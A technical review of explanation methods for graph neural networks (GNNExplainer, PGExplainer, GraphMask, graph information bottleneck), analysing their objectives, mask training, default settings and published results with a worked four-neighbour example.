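The GNNExplainer paper does not specify which distribution H(Y) belongs to. The natural reading is the entropy of the prediction on the full computation graph. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write the term as H(Y | G_c). Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, also condition it on the full graph and its features. On this reading, the objective is the drop in the network's uncertainty when it receives the subgraph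 instead of the whole graph.

In the four-neighbour example, H(Y) is 0.365. The table gives the objective for several subgraphs, together with the cross-entropy for the predicted class "+".

| Edges kept | Score | Probability of "+" | Entropy | Stated objective | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.127 |
| a (or b) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.049 |
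| c | −4 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.275 | 4.018 |
| d | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.328 | 0.693 |
| a and b | 6 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 0.348 | 0.002 |

If the explanation may contain only one edge, the stated objective selects c, even though c is evidence against the prediction. Given c alone, the network predicts "−" with probability 0.982, so the explanation of a "+" prediction would be a subgraph that the network classifies as "−". Minimising cross-entropy selects a or b instead.

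Entropy is low for any confident prediction, whichever class it favours, so a score of −4 gives lower entropy than a score of 3 because it is further from 0. This makes c a counterexample to Ying and colleagues' claim that a subgraph with minimal uncertainty in effect maximises the probability of the predicted class.

With no limit on size, the disagreement disappears in this kind of network. The full score is positive, so the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. The most extreme score any subgraph can reach is therefore the sum of the positive contributions, here 6. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that for a one-layer linear network the objective is highest when the subgraph consists of the edges with positive contributions. They write the entropy as minus the logarithm of the predicted class's probability, which is the cross-entropy, but by the argument above the result holds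 for both. An explanation without a size limit is of little use, though, and the result fails for entropy once the limit is tight.

### From a subgraph to a soft mask

The network and its prediction on the full graph are fixed, so H(Y) is constant and maximising the objective amounts to minimising H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S). Dropping H(Y) removes the only term that depends on the original prediction, though it measured only how uncertain that prediction was, not which class it favoured.

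To use gradient descent, Ying and colleagues replace the subgraph with a fractional adjacency matrix, A_S. An adjacency matrix has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Each entry of A_S can be anything from 0 to 1 but can't exceed the corresponding entry of the original matrix, so A_S can weaken edges but not add new ones. The result may not correspond to any subgraph. In the example, setting a and b to 0.4 and the other two edges to 0 gives a score of 2.4 and a probability of 0.917 for "+". No subset of the four edges gives that score, and the network never received an edge with a weight of 0.4 in training.

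Ying and colleagues then interpret each fraction as the probability that an edge is present. The subgraph becomes random, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average entropy over all the subgraphs that might be drawn:

minimise E[ H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S) ]

They also assume that edges are present or absent independently of one another (a mean-field approximation). A computation graph with 20 edges then needs 20 probabilities instead of one for each of its 1,048,576 subgraphs. But independent probabilities cannot represent a choice between alternatives. Either a or b would be a good one-edge explanation, so one might want a distribution that picks exactly one of them, each with probability 0.5. If each edge instead has an independent probability of 0.5, exactly one appears only half the time, and both or neither appear a quarter of the time each.

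Averaging over random subgraphs would still require many runs of the network. The next step moves the average inside the entropy, so that the network runs once on the average graph:

minimise H(Y | G = E[G_S], X = X_S)

Ying and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality. They say that the new expression is an upper bound on the old one if the entropy is convex, and they concede that this convexity does not hold for neural networks. The direction of the bound is also wrong. For a convex function, the value at the average is at most the average of the values, so the new expression would be a lower bound, and making it small does not guarantee that the old one is small.

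Even in the four-neighbour example, the entropy is neither convex nor concave, so the entropy on the average graph can be higher or lower than the average entropy. Suppose only a can be present, with a probability of 0.5. The average entropy over the two possible graphs is 0.442, while the entropy on the average graph, where the score is 1.5, is 0.475. If instead a and b are certainly present and c has a probability of 0.5, the average entropy is 0.191 and the entropy on the average graph is 0.090. When every probability is 0 or 1, the two expressions are equal because only one subgraph is possible, which is one reason to push the mask towards those values. Ying and colleagues offer an empirical defence: with suitable penalties, the optimisation often ended in a local minimum with a good explanation.

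After this step, the independence assumption no longer affects the result, because the average adjacency matrix depends only on each edge's probability, not on how edges occur together. GNNExplainer's published software never draws a random subgraph.

The last step replaces entropy with cross-entropy. With M as a table of unrestricted numbers, σ as the sigmoid and ⊙ as entry-by-entry multiplication, the loss is

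−ln P(Y = y | G = A_c ⊙ σ(M), X = X_c)

where A_c is the original adjacency matrix and y is the class to explain. Ying and colleagues present this as a modification for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class, as opposed to what makes it confident. It has since become the standard version. Two widely used libraries for graph learning, PyTorch Geometric and DGL, both minimise cross-entropy for classification.

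The change brings the predicted class back into the objective, so c is no longer the best choice. But it ignores the model's original confidence and, with more than two classes, how the remaining probability divides among the others. Keeping only a and b gives a cross-entropy of 0.002, compared with 0.127 for the full graph, so a subgraph can lower the loss by making the network more confident than it was on the full graph.

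For the one-layer example, cross-entropy happens to be convex in the mask, so by Jensen's inequality a soft mask can make an explanation look better than it is. If a alone is present with probability 0.5, the average cross-entropy over the two possible graphs is 0.371, but the soft mask with m(a) = 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.201.

### Why the objective is not mutual information

The standard conditional entropy, as defined in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018), is an average over all values of the known variable, whereas H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S) uses a single value. Li and Saúde give the general definition and then the formula for one subgraph on the same page, without noting the difference.

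We can compute a real mutual information in the four-neighbour example by letting G be one of the four single-edge subgraphs, each with probability one quarter. Before we know G, the probability of "+" is 0.606 and the entropy is 0.671. Once we know G, the remaining entropy is 0.191 for a or b, 0.090 for c and 0.693 for d, which averages 0.291. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.38. Entropy falls by 0.48 for a or b and by 0.58 for c, but it rises by 0.02 for d, so learning that G is d makes the prediction slightly less certain.

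*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) calls the reduction in uncertainty from a single value "response-specific information", a term from research on how much a particular neural response reveals about a stimulus. It can be negative, and its weighted average is the mutual information.

GNNExplainer's objective also differs slightly from response-specific information, because it uses a different H(Y). In the calculation above, H(Y) was 0.671, the entropy of the prediction averaged over the possible subgraphs, which depends on the subgraphs' probabilities. The stated objective must instead use the full graph's value, 0.365, because the first step of the derivation requires H(Y) to be constant. As a result, d scores −0.328 under the stated objective instead of −0.02.

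Maximising the true mutual information between the prediction and a random subgraph G of one input would not repair the objective, because the result would be useless as an explanation. If G is always the same subgraph, observing it gives no information, so the mutual information is 0 however good the subgraph is. The mutual information is high when different subgraphs lead to opposite predictions. For example, a distribution that selects a and b together half the time and c alone the other half has a mutual information of 0.639, close to the maximum of 0.693, because the subgraph almost determines the class.

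Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, define the objective more carefully. They treat the mask as random and seek high mutual information between the original prediction and the prediction on the masked graph. They call this intractable and use cross-entropy instead, as Ying and colleagues do. For a single fixed graph, the objective has a more basic problem than computing time. The original prediction does not depend on the mask, so unless some further assumption links the two predictions, they are independent and their mutual information is 0 for every mask.

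Mutual information makes sense when the input graph varies. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) treats graphs, labels and explanations as random variables and seeks explanations that carry little information about the whole graph but much about the label. The conditional entropy is then an average over many graphs, so it describes a method's behaviour across a dataset. A mask trained on one prediction does not estimate this average.

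Later papers have nevertheless kept this description. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, repeats both the formula and the argument that H(Y) is constant. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), still presents the formula as mutual information. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), a comparison of explainers in particle physics, adds that minimising the conditional entropy finds the subgraph on which the model's prediction is most certain. That is accurate for the entropy version, which selects c as the best one-edge subgraph in the four-neighbour example. Cai and colleagues equate the mutual information objective with sufficiency. This fits the cross-entropy version but not the entropy version, because c alone does not preserve the predicted class.

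A reader can therefore ignore the mutual information and treat GNNExplainer as a search for a small weighted subgraph on which the network gives a chosen class a high probability. It would be a mistake to report the final loss as an amount of information.

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) criticises the objective on different grounds. A subgraph may share information with the prediction that the original graph does not share, and the paper argues that only information common to all three should count. In practice, its method also requires the network's internal representation of the explanation to resemble that of the full graph. If we treat the score in the four-neighbour example as the representation, the full graph has a value of 2, a and b each have 3, d has 0 and c has −4. The best single edge is again a or b. The pair of a and b has the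 lowest cross-entropy, but its value of 6 would be a poor match for the full graph's 2.

### Training the mask

The loss in current software combines the cross-entropy with two penalties on the edge mask:

loss = −ln P(y | masked graph) + α · Σ m(e) + β · mean of h(m(e))

Here m(e) is the mask value of edge e, and h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the entropy of the mask value itself, which has nothing to do with the entropy of the prediction. It is 0.693 at m = 0.5 and 0 when m is 0 or 1. The first penalty makes the mask small, and the second discourages fractions. Training runs as follows:

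1. The user chooses the class y. DGL uses the class that the model predicts, and PyTorch Geometric accepts any target class.
2. The software draws a random number M for each edge from a normal distribution centred on 0. The mask value is m = σ(M), so it starts near 0.5.
3. The network runs with each message multiplied by its edge's mask value. This is not the same operation as deleting an edge, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that one GNNExplainer ranking can score differently under the two.
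4. The software computes the loss and its gradient, and an optimiser called Adam adjusts each M.
5. After 100 repetitions of steps 3 and 4, it returns σ(M) for every edge.

In the four-neighbour example with every mask value at 0.5, the score is 1 and the probability of "+" is 0.731. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the mask values are −0.807 for a and b, +1.076 for c and 0 for d. Gradient descent therefore raises a and b and lowers c. The size penalty adds a small positive gradient to every edge, which is enough to lower d. If training continues long enough, a and b approach 1 while c and d approach 0.

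The choice of y matters most when the model is wrong. Ying and colleagues suggest setting y to the predicted class to explain why the model made its prediction, and to the true class to find what would lead it to the desired answer. Li and Saúde train their masks on the true label. For a misclassified node, such a mask highlights the evidence for the correct answer and may leave out whatever caused the mistake.

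The computation needed to learn a mask depends on the size of the computation graph, since the mask has one parameter per edge. Ying and colleagues worked with computation graphs of fewer than 100 nodes. Libraries usually store an undirected edge as two directed ones, so a single chemical bond may get two different mask values. DIG, another library of graph explainers, has an option that makes them equal.

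### Setting the penalties and the number of steps

The size penalty can determine how many edges the explanation has. In the four-neighbour example, adding b to an explanation that already contains a lowers the cross-entropy by 0.046, from 0.049 to 0.002 after rounding. With α = 0.005, the usual default, the second edge adds only 0.005 to the penalty, so the best hard mask keeps both. With α = 0.05, it adds 0.05, which is more than the reduction in cross-entropy, so the best hard mask contains a single edge. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would have a different idea of what the network used than a reader who saw only the other.

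A soft mask can have a lower loss than the best hard mask. With α = 0.05 and no entropy penalty, mask values of 0.68 on both a and b give a loss of 0.085, compared with 0.099 for the best hard mask. Any other pair of values with the same sum gives the same loss, which is one way the optimum can fail to be unique. With β = 1, the entropy penalty raises the loss of the 0.68 mask to about 0.40, so it is no longer optimal.

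The entropy penalty also affects how training proceeds. He, Rafiey and colleagues observe that its gradient is 0 at m = 0.5, so on average it has no influence at the start. The cross-entropy and the size penalty determine the first step, and the entropy penalty then pushes each edge's mask value further in the direction it has moved. If an edge's gradient never changes sign, this only speeds up the movement, but if it does, the penalty can keep the edge from reversing. With α = 0.05 and β = 1, both a and b rise from 0.5 at first, and the entropy penalty then pushes both towards 1, although keeping only one edge would give a slightly lower loss.

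An edge that cannot influence the prediction has no cross-entropy gradient, so the penalties alone determine its mask value. In an example from DGL's documentation, the model has one layer, and the computation graph has four nodes and 12 directed edges, with three edges into each node. Only the three edges into the explained node can affect its prediction. Yet seven of the 12 printed mask values are above 0.81, so at least four edges that cannot affect the prediction got high values.

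The random initial values of M explain this. For such an edge, the entropy penalty is stronger than the size penalty whenever M exceeds α/β times the number of edges, which is 0.06 with the defaults and 12 edges. The initial values have a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of nodes, or 0.71 for four nodes. Almost half of the irrelevant edges therefore start above 0.06, and the entropy penalty pushes them up. PyTorch Geometric guards against the problem by recording which edges have a non-zero gradient in the first step and ignoring the rest. In DGL, a user can set β to 0 or discard the edges that can't reach the explained node in as many steps as the network has layers.

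The two libraries also draw their starting values with different amounts of randomness. DGL cuts out the computation graph first, so n is small. PyTorch Geometric sets n to the number of nodes in the graph the user passes in. If that graph is all of Cora, which has 2,708 papers, the standard deviation is 0.027 and every edge starts very close to 0.5.

Mask values also depend on when training stops. Adam scales its steps so that a parameter usually moves by no more than about the learning rate per step. With the default learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, M can change by only about 1, so a mask value that starts at 0.5 can reach only about 0.73 or 0.27. The feature mask in the DGL example is consistent with this limit, with all six printed values between 0.26 and 0.30. Training was probably still lowering these values when it stopped, so they should not be read as importances of about 27%.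 Ying and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 to 300 steps, which by the same reasoning would leave most values between 0.43 and 0.57. In their test of negative evidence, He, Rafiey and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure the masks converged.

Published defaults differ between sources:

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric and DGL | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
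| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
| Edge size penalty, α | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Edge entropy penalty, β | not given | 1.0 | 0.001 |

Ying and colleagues also list a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how nodes are connected. Neither PyTorch Geometric nor DGL includes it. The entropy penalty is a thousand times weaker in one library than in another, so "GNNExplainer with default settings" does not identify a single method. Reported results should include the library, α, β, the learning rate and the number of steps.

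The size penalty sums over the mask values while the entropy penalty averages over them, so the balance between the two shifts with the size of the graph. PyTorch Geometric's documentation recommends adjusting α to the average number of edges per node, especially when that average is higher than in the original paper's datasets. A reasonable approach is to try several values of α, each with enough steps for the masks to settle, and see which edges remain in the explanation at every value.

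### From mask values to an explanation

A soft mask gives each edge a weight, and the user turns it into a subgraph by keeping either every edge above a threshold or the k edges with the highest weights. Ying and colleagues search for the highest threshold that leaves at least K_M edges or nodes, and they include all edges that tie. K_M is therefore a maximum in the formal objective but a minimum in the code that extracts the explanation. They set K_M to the size of the known answer on synthetic data and to 10 on real data.

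Thresholding can change the prediction. In the example with a and b at 0.4, the soft mask gives "+" a probability of 0.917, but a threshold of 0.5 removes every edge and lowers the probability to 0.5. The low loss at the end of training was computed with the soft mask, so it is worth running the network again on the final subgraph.

The edges that remain after thresholding may not be connected. Ying and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer tends to return a connected subgraph in node classification, since an edge with no route to the explained node cannot affect its prediction. This argument holds for hard masks. With a soft mask, information can pass from node w through node a to the explained node v even if the edge from w to a has a value of 0.9 and the edge from a to v only 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would then keep the first edge and delete the second. Li and Saúde note that the top k edges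 may likewise not form a connected piece that includes the explained node. They add a penalty on the entropy of the weighted mask over incoming edges to ensure that at least one edge at the explained node survives. Ying and colleagues instead keep only the connected piece that contains the node after thresholding. In graph classification, where no single node is the target, they keep the largest piece and discard any smaller group of nodes that the network also used.

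Daza and colleagues took 0.5 as the natural threshold for a mask with values between 0 and 1 and tested whether it separates edges with different effects. Their networks produce a vector for each node, and the mask is meant to explain the similarity between two nodes' vectors. For each pair of nodes, they kept only the part of the mask at or above 0.5, then only the part below it, and recorded how the similarity changed. They summarised the results in an overlap score, which is 0 if the two parts always change the similarity in opposite directions and 1 if their effects are indistinguishable.

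For one type of network on Cora, the overlap was 0.451 for GNNExplainer and 0.013 for Integrated Gradients. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, keeping GNNExplainer's low-valued edges raised the similarity by 0.353, while keeping its high-valued edges raised it by only 0.292. These figures do not apply directly to classification, because GNNExplainer was designed for class predictions and a continuous similarity score is a harder case for it. But they show that 0.5 has no fixed meaning as a boundary between relevant and irrelevant edges.

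### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can learn which node features matter while it learns which edges matter. The feature mask F has one value per feature, shared by all nodes in the computation graph. Ying and colleagues first define each value as 0 or 1, then relax it to allow fractions, as they do for edges. They limit the explanation to K_F features and set K_F = 5 in all their experiments.

The obvious way to mask features, multiplying each by its mask value, fails when a value of 0 is informative. Suppose a network classifies papers by the words they contain, and the absence of the word "protein" is strong evidence that a paper is not about biology. The feature for "protein" is then 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by any mask value. The mask value therefore has no effect on the output, its gradient is 0, and the feature looks irrelevant.

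Ying and colleagues solve this by replacing a masked feature with a plausible value instead of with zero:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Z is drawn at random from the feature's values in the data. The network receives the real value X_S when F is 1 and Z when F is 0. In the example, X_S is 0. If Z is 1, a mask value of 0.3 gives an input of 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.7, and a higher mask value moves the input closer to the real value. If the absence of the word matters, a higher mask value also raises the probability of the predicted class, so the feature gets a high mask value. Writing the random input in this form, known as the reparametrisation trick, keeps the randomness in Z and lets gradients reach F.

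Li and Saúde describe a version of GNNExplainer that samples Z only once, before training, so a different sample can produce a different mask. Repeating the optimisation for many samples is slow. They propose prediction difference analysis instead, which replaces a feature with random values and measures the drop in the predicted probability. It needs no training, so taking many samples is fast, but it examines each feature separately.

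PyTorch Geometric and DGL skip the sampling and multiply the features by the sigmoid of the mask, so the problem with zeros returns. A word that appears in none of the papers in a computation graph always has a gradient of 0, however much its absence influenced the prediction. Users who care about absent features can add the sampling step themselves or use a method with an explicit baseline. PyTorch Geometric also offers masks with one value per node or a separate value for every feature of every node. The last option is the most detailed but needs many more parameters. A computation graph of 50 papers with Cora's 1,433 word features would need 71,650.

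### Prototypes for a class

To describe what the predictions of a whole class have in common, Ying and colleagues combine several explanations into a prototype. They begin with a reference node, the one whose representation in the network is closest to the average for the class, and compute its explanation. They then explain other members of the class and match the nodes of each explanation to those of the reference. The matching minimises

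|PᵀA_vP − A*| + |PᵀX_v − X*|

where A_v and X_v are the adjacency matrix and features of the explanation to be matched, A* and X* are those of the reference, and P is a table of soft correspondences between their nodes. The first term asks for the same connections after matching, and the second asks for similar features. Once all the explanations share the reference's numbering of nodes, the prototype is the median of their adjacency matrices.

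Ying and colleagues used ten explanations per class. For mutagenic molecules, the prototype contained the nitro group, NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutagenicity. Ying and colleagues note that exact matching is related to the NP-hard problem of finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, and that approximate matching works best when the explanations are small. Poor matches can blur the prototype or erase part of it.

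The median protects against an occasional bad explanation, but it also hides minority patterns. If six of ten molecules are classified because of one group of atoms and four because of another, an edge that belongs only to the second group appears in four of the ten aligned matrices. Its median is 0, so the prototype would show only the first group. Making a separate prototype for each cluster of similar explanations would reveal both groups.

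## Training one explainer for many predictions: PGExplainer and its successors

GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for every prediction, so explaining 4,000 molecules takes 4,000 optimisations, none of which reuses results from the others. A shared explainer is a small network trained on a set of example predictions to score edges. It can then score the edges of a new graph in one pass without retraining. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, the 2020 paper that introduced PGExplainer, gives the time complexity of a new explanation as O(|E|), where |E| is the number of edges, compared with O(T|E|) for GNNExplainer with T training steps.

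Sharing one explainer across many predictions also prevents it from fitting each mask freely to a single prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this restriction makes explanations better or worse.

### Edges as weighted coin flips

PGExplainer starts from the same objective as GNNExplainer and also treats each edge as an independent Bernoulli variable, kept with probability θ. The probability of a subgraph is then the product of θ for each edge it keeps and 1 − θ for each edge it drops. If θ is 0.9 for a and b in the four-neighbour example and 0.1 for c and d, the subgraph containing only a and b has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

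GNNExplainer replaces the random subgraph with its average, whereas PGExplainer draws samples. A sampled 0 or 1 is no use for gradient descent, because a slight increase in θ usually leaves the sample unchanged. PGExplainer therefore uses the binary concrete relaxation, which replaces each coin flip with a fraction:

ê = σ( (ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, ω = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) is the log-odds of keeping the edge, and τ is the temperature. All the randomness comes from ε, so gradients can reach ω.

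An edge with θ = 0.8 has ω = 1.386. If the draw is ε = 0.3, then log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω = −0.847 + 1.386 = 0.539. The edge weight is σ(0.269) = 0.567 at τ = 2 and σ(5.39) = 0.995 at τ = 0.1. If the draw is 0.1 instead, the weights are 0.400 and 0.0003. The weight exceeds 0.5 whenever ε exceeds 0.2, which happens 80% of the time at any temperature. A low temperature pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, but it usually also shrinks the gradient. For the draw of 0.1, the gradient with respect to ω is 0.12 at τ = 2 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

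The PGExplainer experiments lowered the temperature from 5.0 to 2.0 over 30 passes through the training examples, because relatively high temperatures worked well. Even at τ = 2, an edge with θ = 0.8 gets a weight above 0.9 in only about 5% of draws. The GNN therefore receives mostly weakened edges while the explainer trains, although the final explanation consists of edges at full weight. As with GNNExplainer, the user should run the GNN again on the final subgraph.

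Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, avoid fractional weights with a straight-through estimator. In the forward pass they round each sampled weight to 0 or 1, and in the backward pass they compute gradients as if no rounding had happened. This made the entropy penalty on the mask unnecessary in their experiments. They also had to change the GIN they explained, because a standard GIN layer ignores edge weights and a mask would have had no effect.

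In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, an extended version of the PGExplainer paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the randomness in ε helps. They restricted ε to the range from s to 1 − s, so s = 0.5 removes the noise. On Mutagenicity, sampling consistently improved the explanations. On a synthetic dataset of trees with attached cycles, a moderately narrowed range did better than no noise.

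### The scoring network and its loss

PGExplainer does not store a separate ω for every edge. A small neural network computes it from the node representations z in the last layer of the trained GNN:

ωᵢⱼ = MLP( zᵢ, zⱼ, zᵥ ) for node classification

ωᵢⱼ = MLP( zᵢ, zⱼ ) for graph classification

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network without graph structure. For node classification, the MLP also takes zᵥ, the representation of the node to explain, because an edge's importance depends on which node is being explained. In the original experiments, each representation had 20 numbers and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units, so it had about 4,000 parameters regardless of the graph's size.

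Training repeats four steps:

1. The MLP computes ω for every edge of a training example.
2. The software draws K relaxed graphs and runs the frozen GNN on each.
3. It compares the resulting predictions with the prediction on the full graph.
4. It updates the MLP to reduce the loss, summed over all examples i.

Apart from penalties, the loss is

−Σᵢ Σₖ Σ_c P(c | Gᵢ) ln P(c | Ĝᵢₖ)

where Gᵢ is the full graph, Ĝᵢₖ is the k-th sample and c runs over the classes. The target is the GNN's full set of probabilities, whereas GNNExplainer's usual loss has a single class as its target. In the four-neighbour example, the target is 0.881 for "+" and 0.119 for "−". Keeping only a and b now gives a cross-entropy of 0.718, because the network becomes too confident. Keeping a alone gives 0.406, and keeping a, b and c gives 0.365, the lowest possible value. The formula therefore favours explanations that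 reproduce the original confidence, which can mean keeping negative evidence. An implementation that uses only the predicted class loses this property.

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* defines its size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of ω, which is smallest when every ω is 0. Taken literally, this would pull every edge's probability towards 0.5 rather than 0. A penalty on the edge weights ê has the intended effect. The paper also proposes a budget penalty, which applies only when the weights add up to more than a chosen limit, and a connectivity penalty, which rises when two edges that share a node have very different weights. The main experiments used neither. When Luo and colleagues later tested the connectivity penalty, it reduced the average number of separate pieces in an explanation from 1.62 to 1.50 on one dataset.

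### How much time sharing saves

The original paper reported that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, excluding the time needed to train the shared explainer. Luo and colleagues also list the training time, so readers can calculate how many predictions a user has to explain before PGExplainer saves time overall. The first five datasets in the table are synthetic, and the last is Mutagenicity, which both papers call MUTAG.

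| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, with training | Explanations needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 ms | 10.9 ms | 4.6 s | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 ms | 24.1 ms | 25.4 s | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 690 ms | 6.4 ms | 6.1 s | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 ms | 6.7 ms | 18.5 s | 27 |
| BA-2motifs | 935 ms | 80.1 ms | 9.9 s | 12 |
| Mutagenicity | 410 ms | 9.7 ms | 42.6 s | 107 |

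Other measurements support the speed claim. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a GCN, using code that Lars Holdijk and colleagues had written to replicate the method, and found PGExplainer 6 to 103 times faster. Yuan and colleagues, who developed neither method, timed both for their SubgraphX paper. Their timings imply that PGExplainer's total time, including training, falls below GNNExplainer's after 23 molecules.

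The quality of the explanations has been harder to reproduce. Guerra and colleagues ran the original code with the original settings and got higher accuracy than published on BA-2motifs and much lower accuracy on Mutagenicity. However, they explained a GIN, while the original paper used a different network, so the code may not be the only cause.

A shared explainer still explains one prediction at a time. PGExplainer's MLP applies the same scoring rule to every graph, but each mask it outputs is for a particular input and does not describe a class. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* included requests to ensure that the work was reproducible and to stop describing the results as "global explanations", but the extended version uses that phrase again.

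### GraphMask and the problem of hindsight

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed a shared explainer at about the same time, partly for speed. They also argue that a mask fitted to a single example suffers from hindsight bias. The prediction is already known, and the optimisation searches for the smallest subgraph that reproduces it, so it can discard edges that the network used.

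Their method, GraphMask, decides separately for each layer whether an edge's message matters. It replaces a masked message with a learned baseline:

m̃ = z · m + (1 − z) · b

Here m is the original message, z is a gate that should be 0 or 1, and b is a baseline vector that all edges in the layer share. The baseline matters because some edges affect a network only through the number of neighbours. Suppose the four-neighbour network averaged its messages instead of adding them. The score would be 2/4 = 0.5, and deleting d would raise it to 2/3 = 0.667, although d's message is 0. Replacing that message with a baseline of 0 leaves the score at 0.5.

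A small network computes each gate from the message and the current representations of the two nodes that the edge connects. These inputs are available to the GNN when it computes the message, so the gate cannot depend on later layers or on the prediction. PGExplainer is less strict because it uses last-layer representations, which in node classification include the one from which the GNN computes the predicted class.

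Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the change in the output below a tolerance β:

max over λ, min over gates and baselines: Σ (open gates) + λ · (change in output − β)

The multiplier λ grows while the change in output exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, so the user chooses an acceptable change in the prediction instead of a weight for the size penalty. GraphMask samples its gates from the Hard Concrete distribution, a variant of the binary concrete distribution that can produce exact zeros. Exact zeros matter because even a gate of 0.01 could let information through.

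Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the hindsight argument on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. A one-layer GNN learned to tell without errors whether a star had more edges of colour x than of colour y. It must count both colours to do this, so the correct explanation consists of exactly the edges of those two colours. In the results below, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method selected.

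| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask trained across examples | 98.8% | 100% |

A single edge of colour x is enough to preserve the answer if x outnumbers y, and an empty graph is enough otherwise. GNNExplainer and the exhaustive search found these solutions, so they optimised their objective correctly. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a minimal sufficient subgraph as an account of what the network used. The shared version of GraphMask avoided the shortcut because the count does not exist until the network has added up all the messages. Its gates therefore cannot depend on which colour is more common, and they have to keep both.

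A test on a real question-answering model supports the same conclusion. The model has three layers and passes messages between mentions of entities in a set of documents. The shared version of GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, 51.6% of them in the bottom layer, and changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted GraphMask to each example separately, only 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top one. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer 4.3% of its total importance. Yet dropping all the messages in the bottom layer cut accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, but the difference is large and is consistent with the shared version's results.

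Separate masks for each layer also show which layers use an edge, whereas a single mask for the whole network can show only whether the edge matters. In this model, one type of edge joins mentions that have no other relation. These edges made up 31.9% of all the edges GraphMask kept, and it kept them only in the bottom layer.

### The graph information bottleneck

A size limit is a crude way to keep explanations simple, because edges differ in how much they reveal. An edge that appears in every molecule carries no information about which molecule the network received, while a rare one may almost identify it. The graph information bottleneck therefore penalises information itself:

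minimise I(G; G′) − α · I(G′; Y)

G is a random input graph, G′ is its explanation and Y is its label. The first term measures how much information the explanation carries about the input, the second measures how much it carries about the label, and α sets the balance between the two.

*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* proves that this objective has trivial solutions whenever the graph determines the label, and in some other cases. An explainer can be optimal even if its output depends only on the class.

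Suppose half the molecules in a dataset are harmless, a quarter are mutagenic because of a nitro group (NO₂), and a quarter are mutagenic because of an amino group (NH₂). A correct explainer returns the group that is present, or nothing for a harmless molecule. Its output fully determines the label, and I(G; G′) is 1.040. A second explainer returns one carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and nothing for the others. Its output also fully determines the label, but I(G; G′) is only 0.693. The second explainer scores better on the objective for every value of α, because the objective penalises information about which group was responsible.

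The proof generalises this example by taking any optimal explainer and replacing each explanation with a random one drawn from those it gives to graphs of the same class. The new explanations contain just as much information about the label and no more about the input. However, the proof does not require the replacement to be part of the input graph, whereas a real explainer can only return edges from that graph. A real explainer can still use a code, as in the example, if the graphs share edges such as carbon–carbon bonds.

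The paper's remedy is to replace the second term with the cross-entropy between the label and the trained model's prediction on the explanation:

minimise I(G; G′) + α · CE( Y, f(G′) )

With this cross-entropy as the objective, an explanation scores well only if the model f predicts the label from it. The bond that stands for "mutagenic" no longer helps unless f already classifies it as mutagenic. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer had already used this cross-entropy as an approximation of their stated objective because it was easier to compute. The theorem is therefore an objection to the stated objective and not to the software, and it justifies the approximation better than the original papers did.

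### Why joint training makes codes easier

The remedy works only if f is fixed. Suppose an explainer for the four-neighbour network returns only the edge from d when the prediction is "+", and no edges when it is "−". If the network's weights are frozen, d alone gives a probability of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.693, so the explainer cannot use d to signal "+". If the classifier trains together with the explainer, its weights can change until d alone produces "+" and an empty graph produces "−". The cross-entropy then falls towards 0, although d had no influence on the original prediction. The explainer can learn when to return d because its inputs, the node representations, already contain most or all of the information that determines the class.

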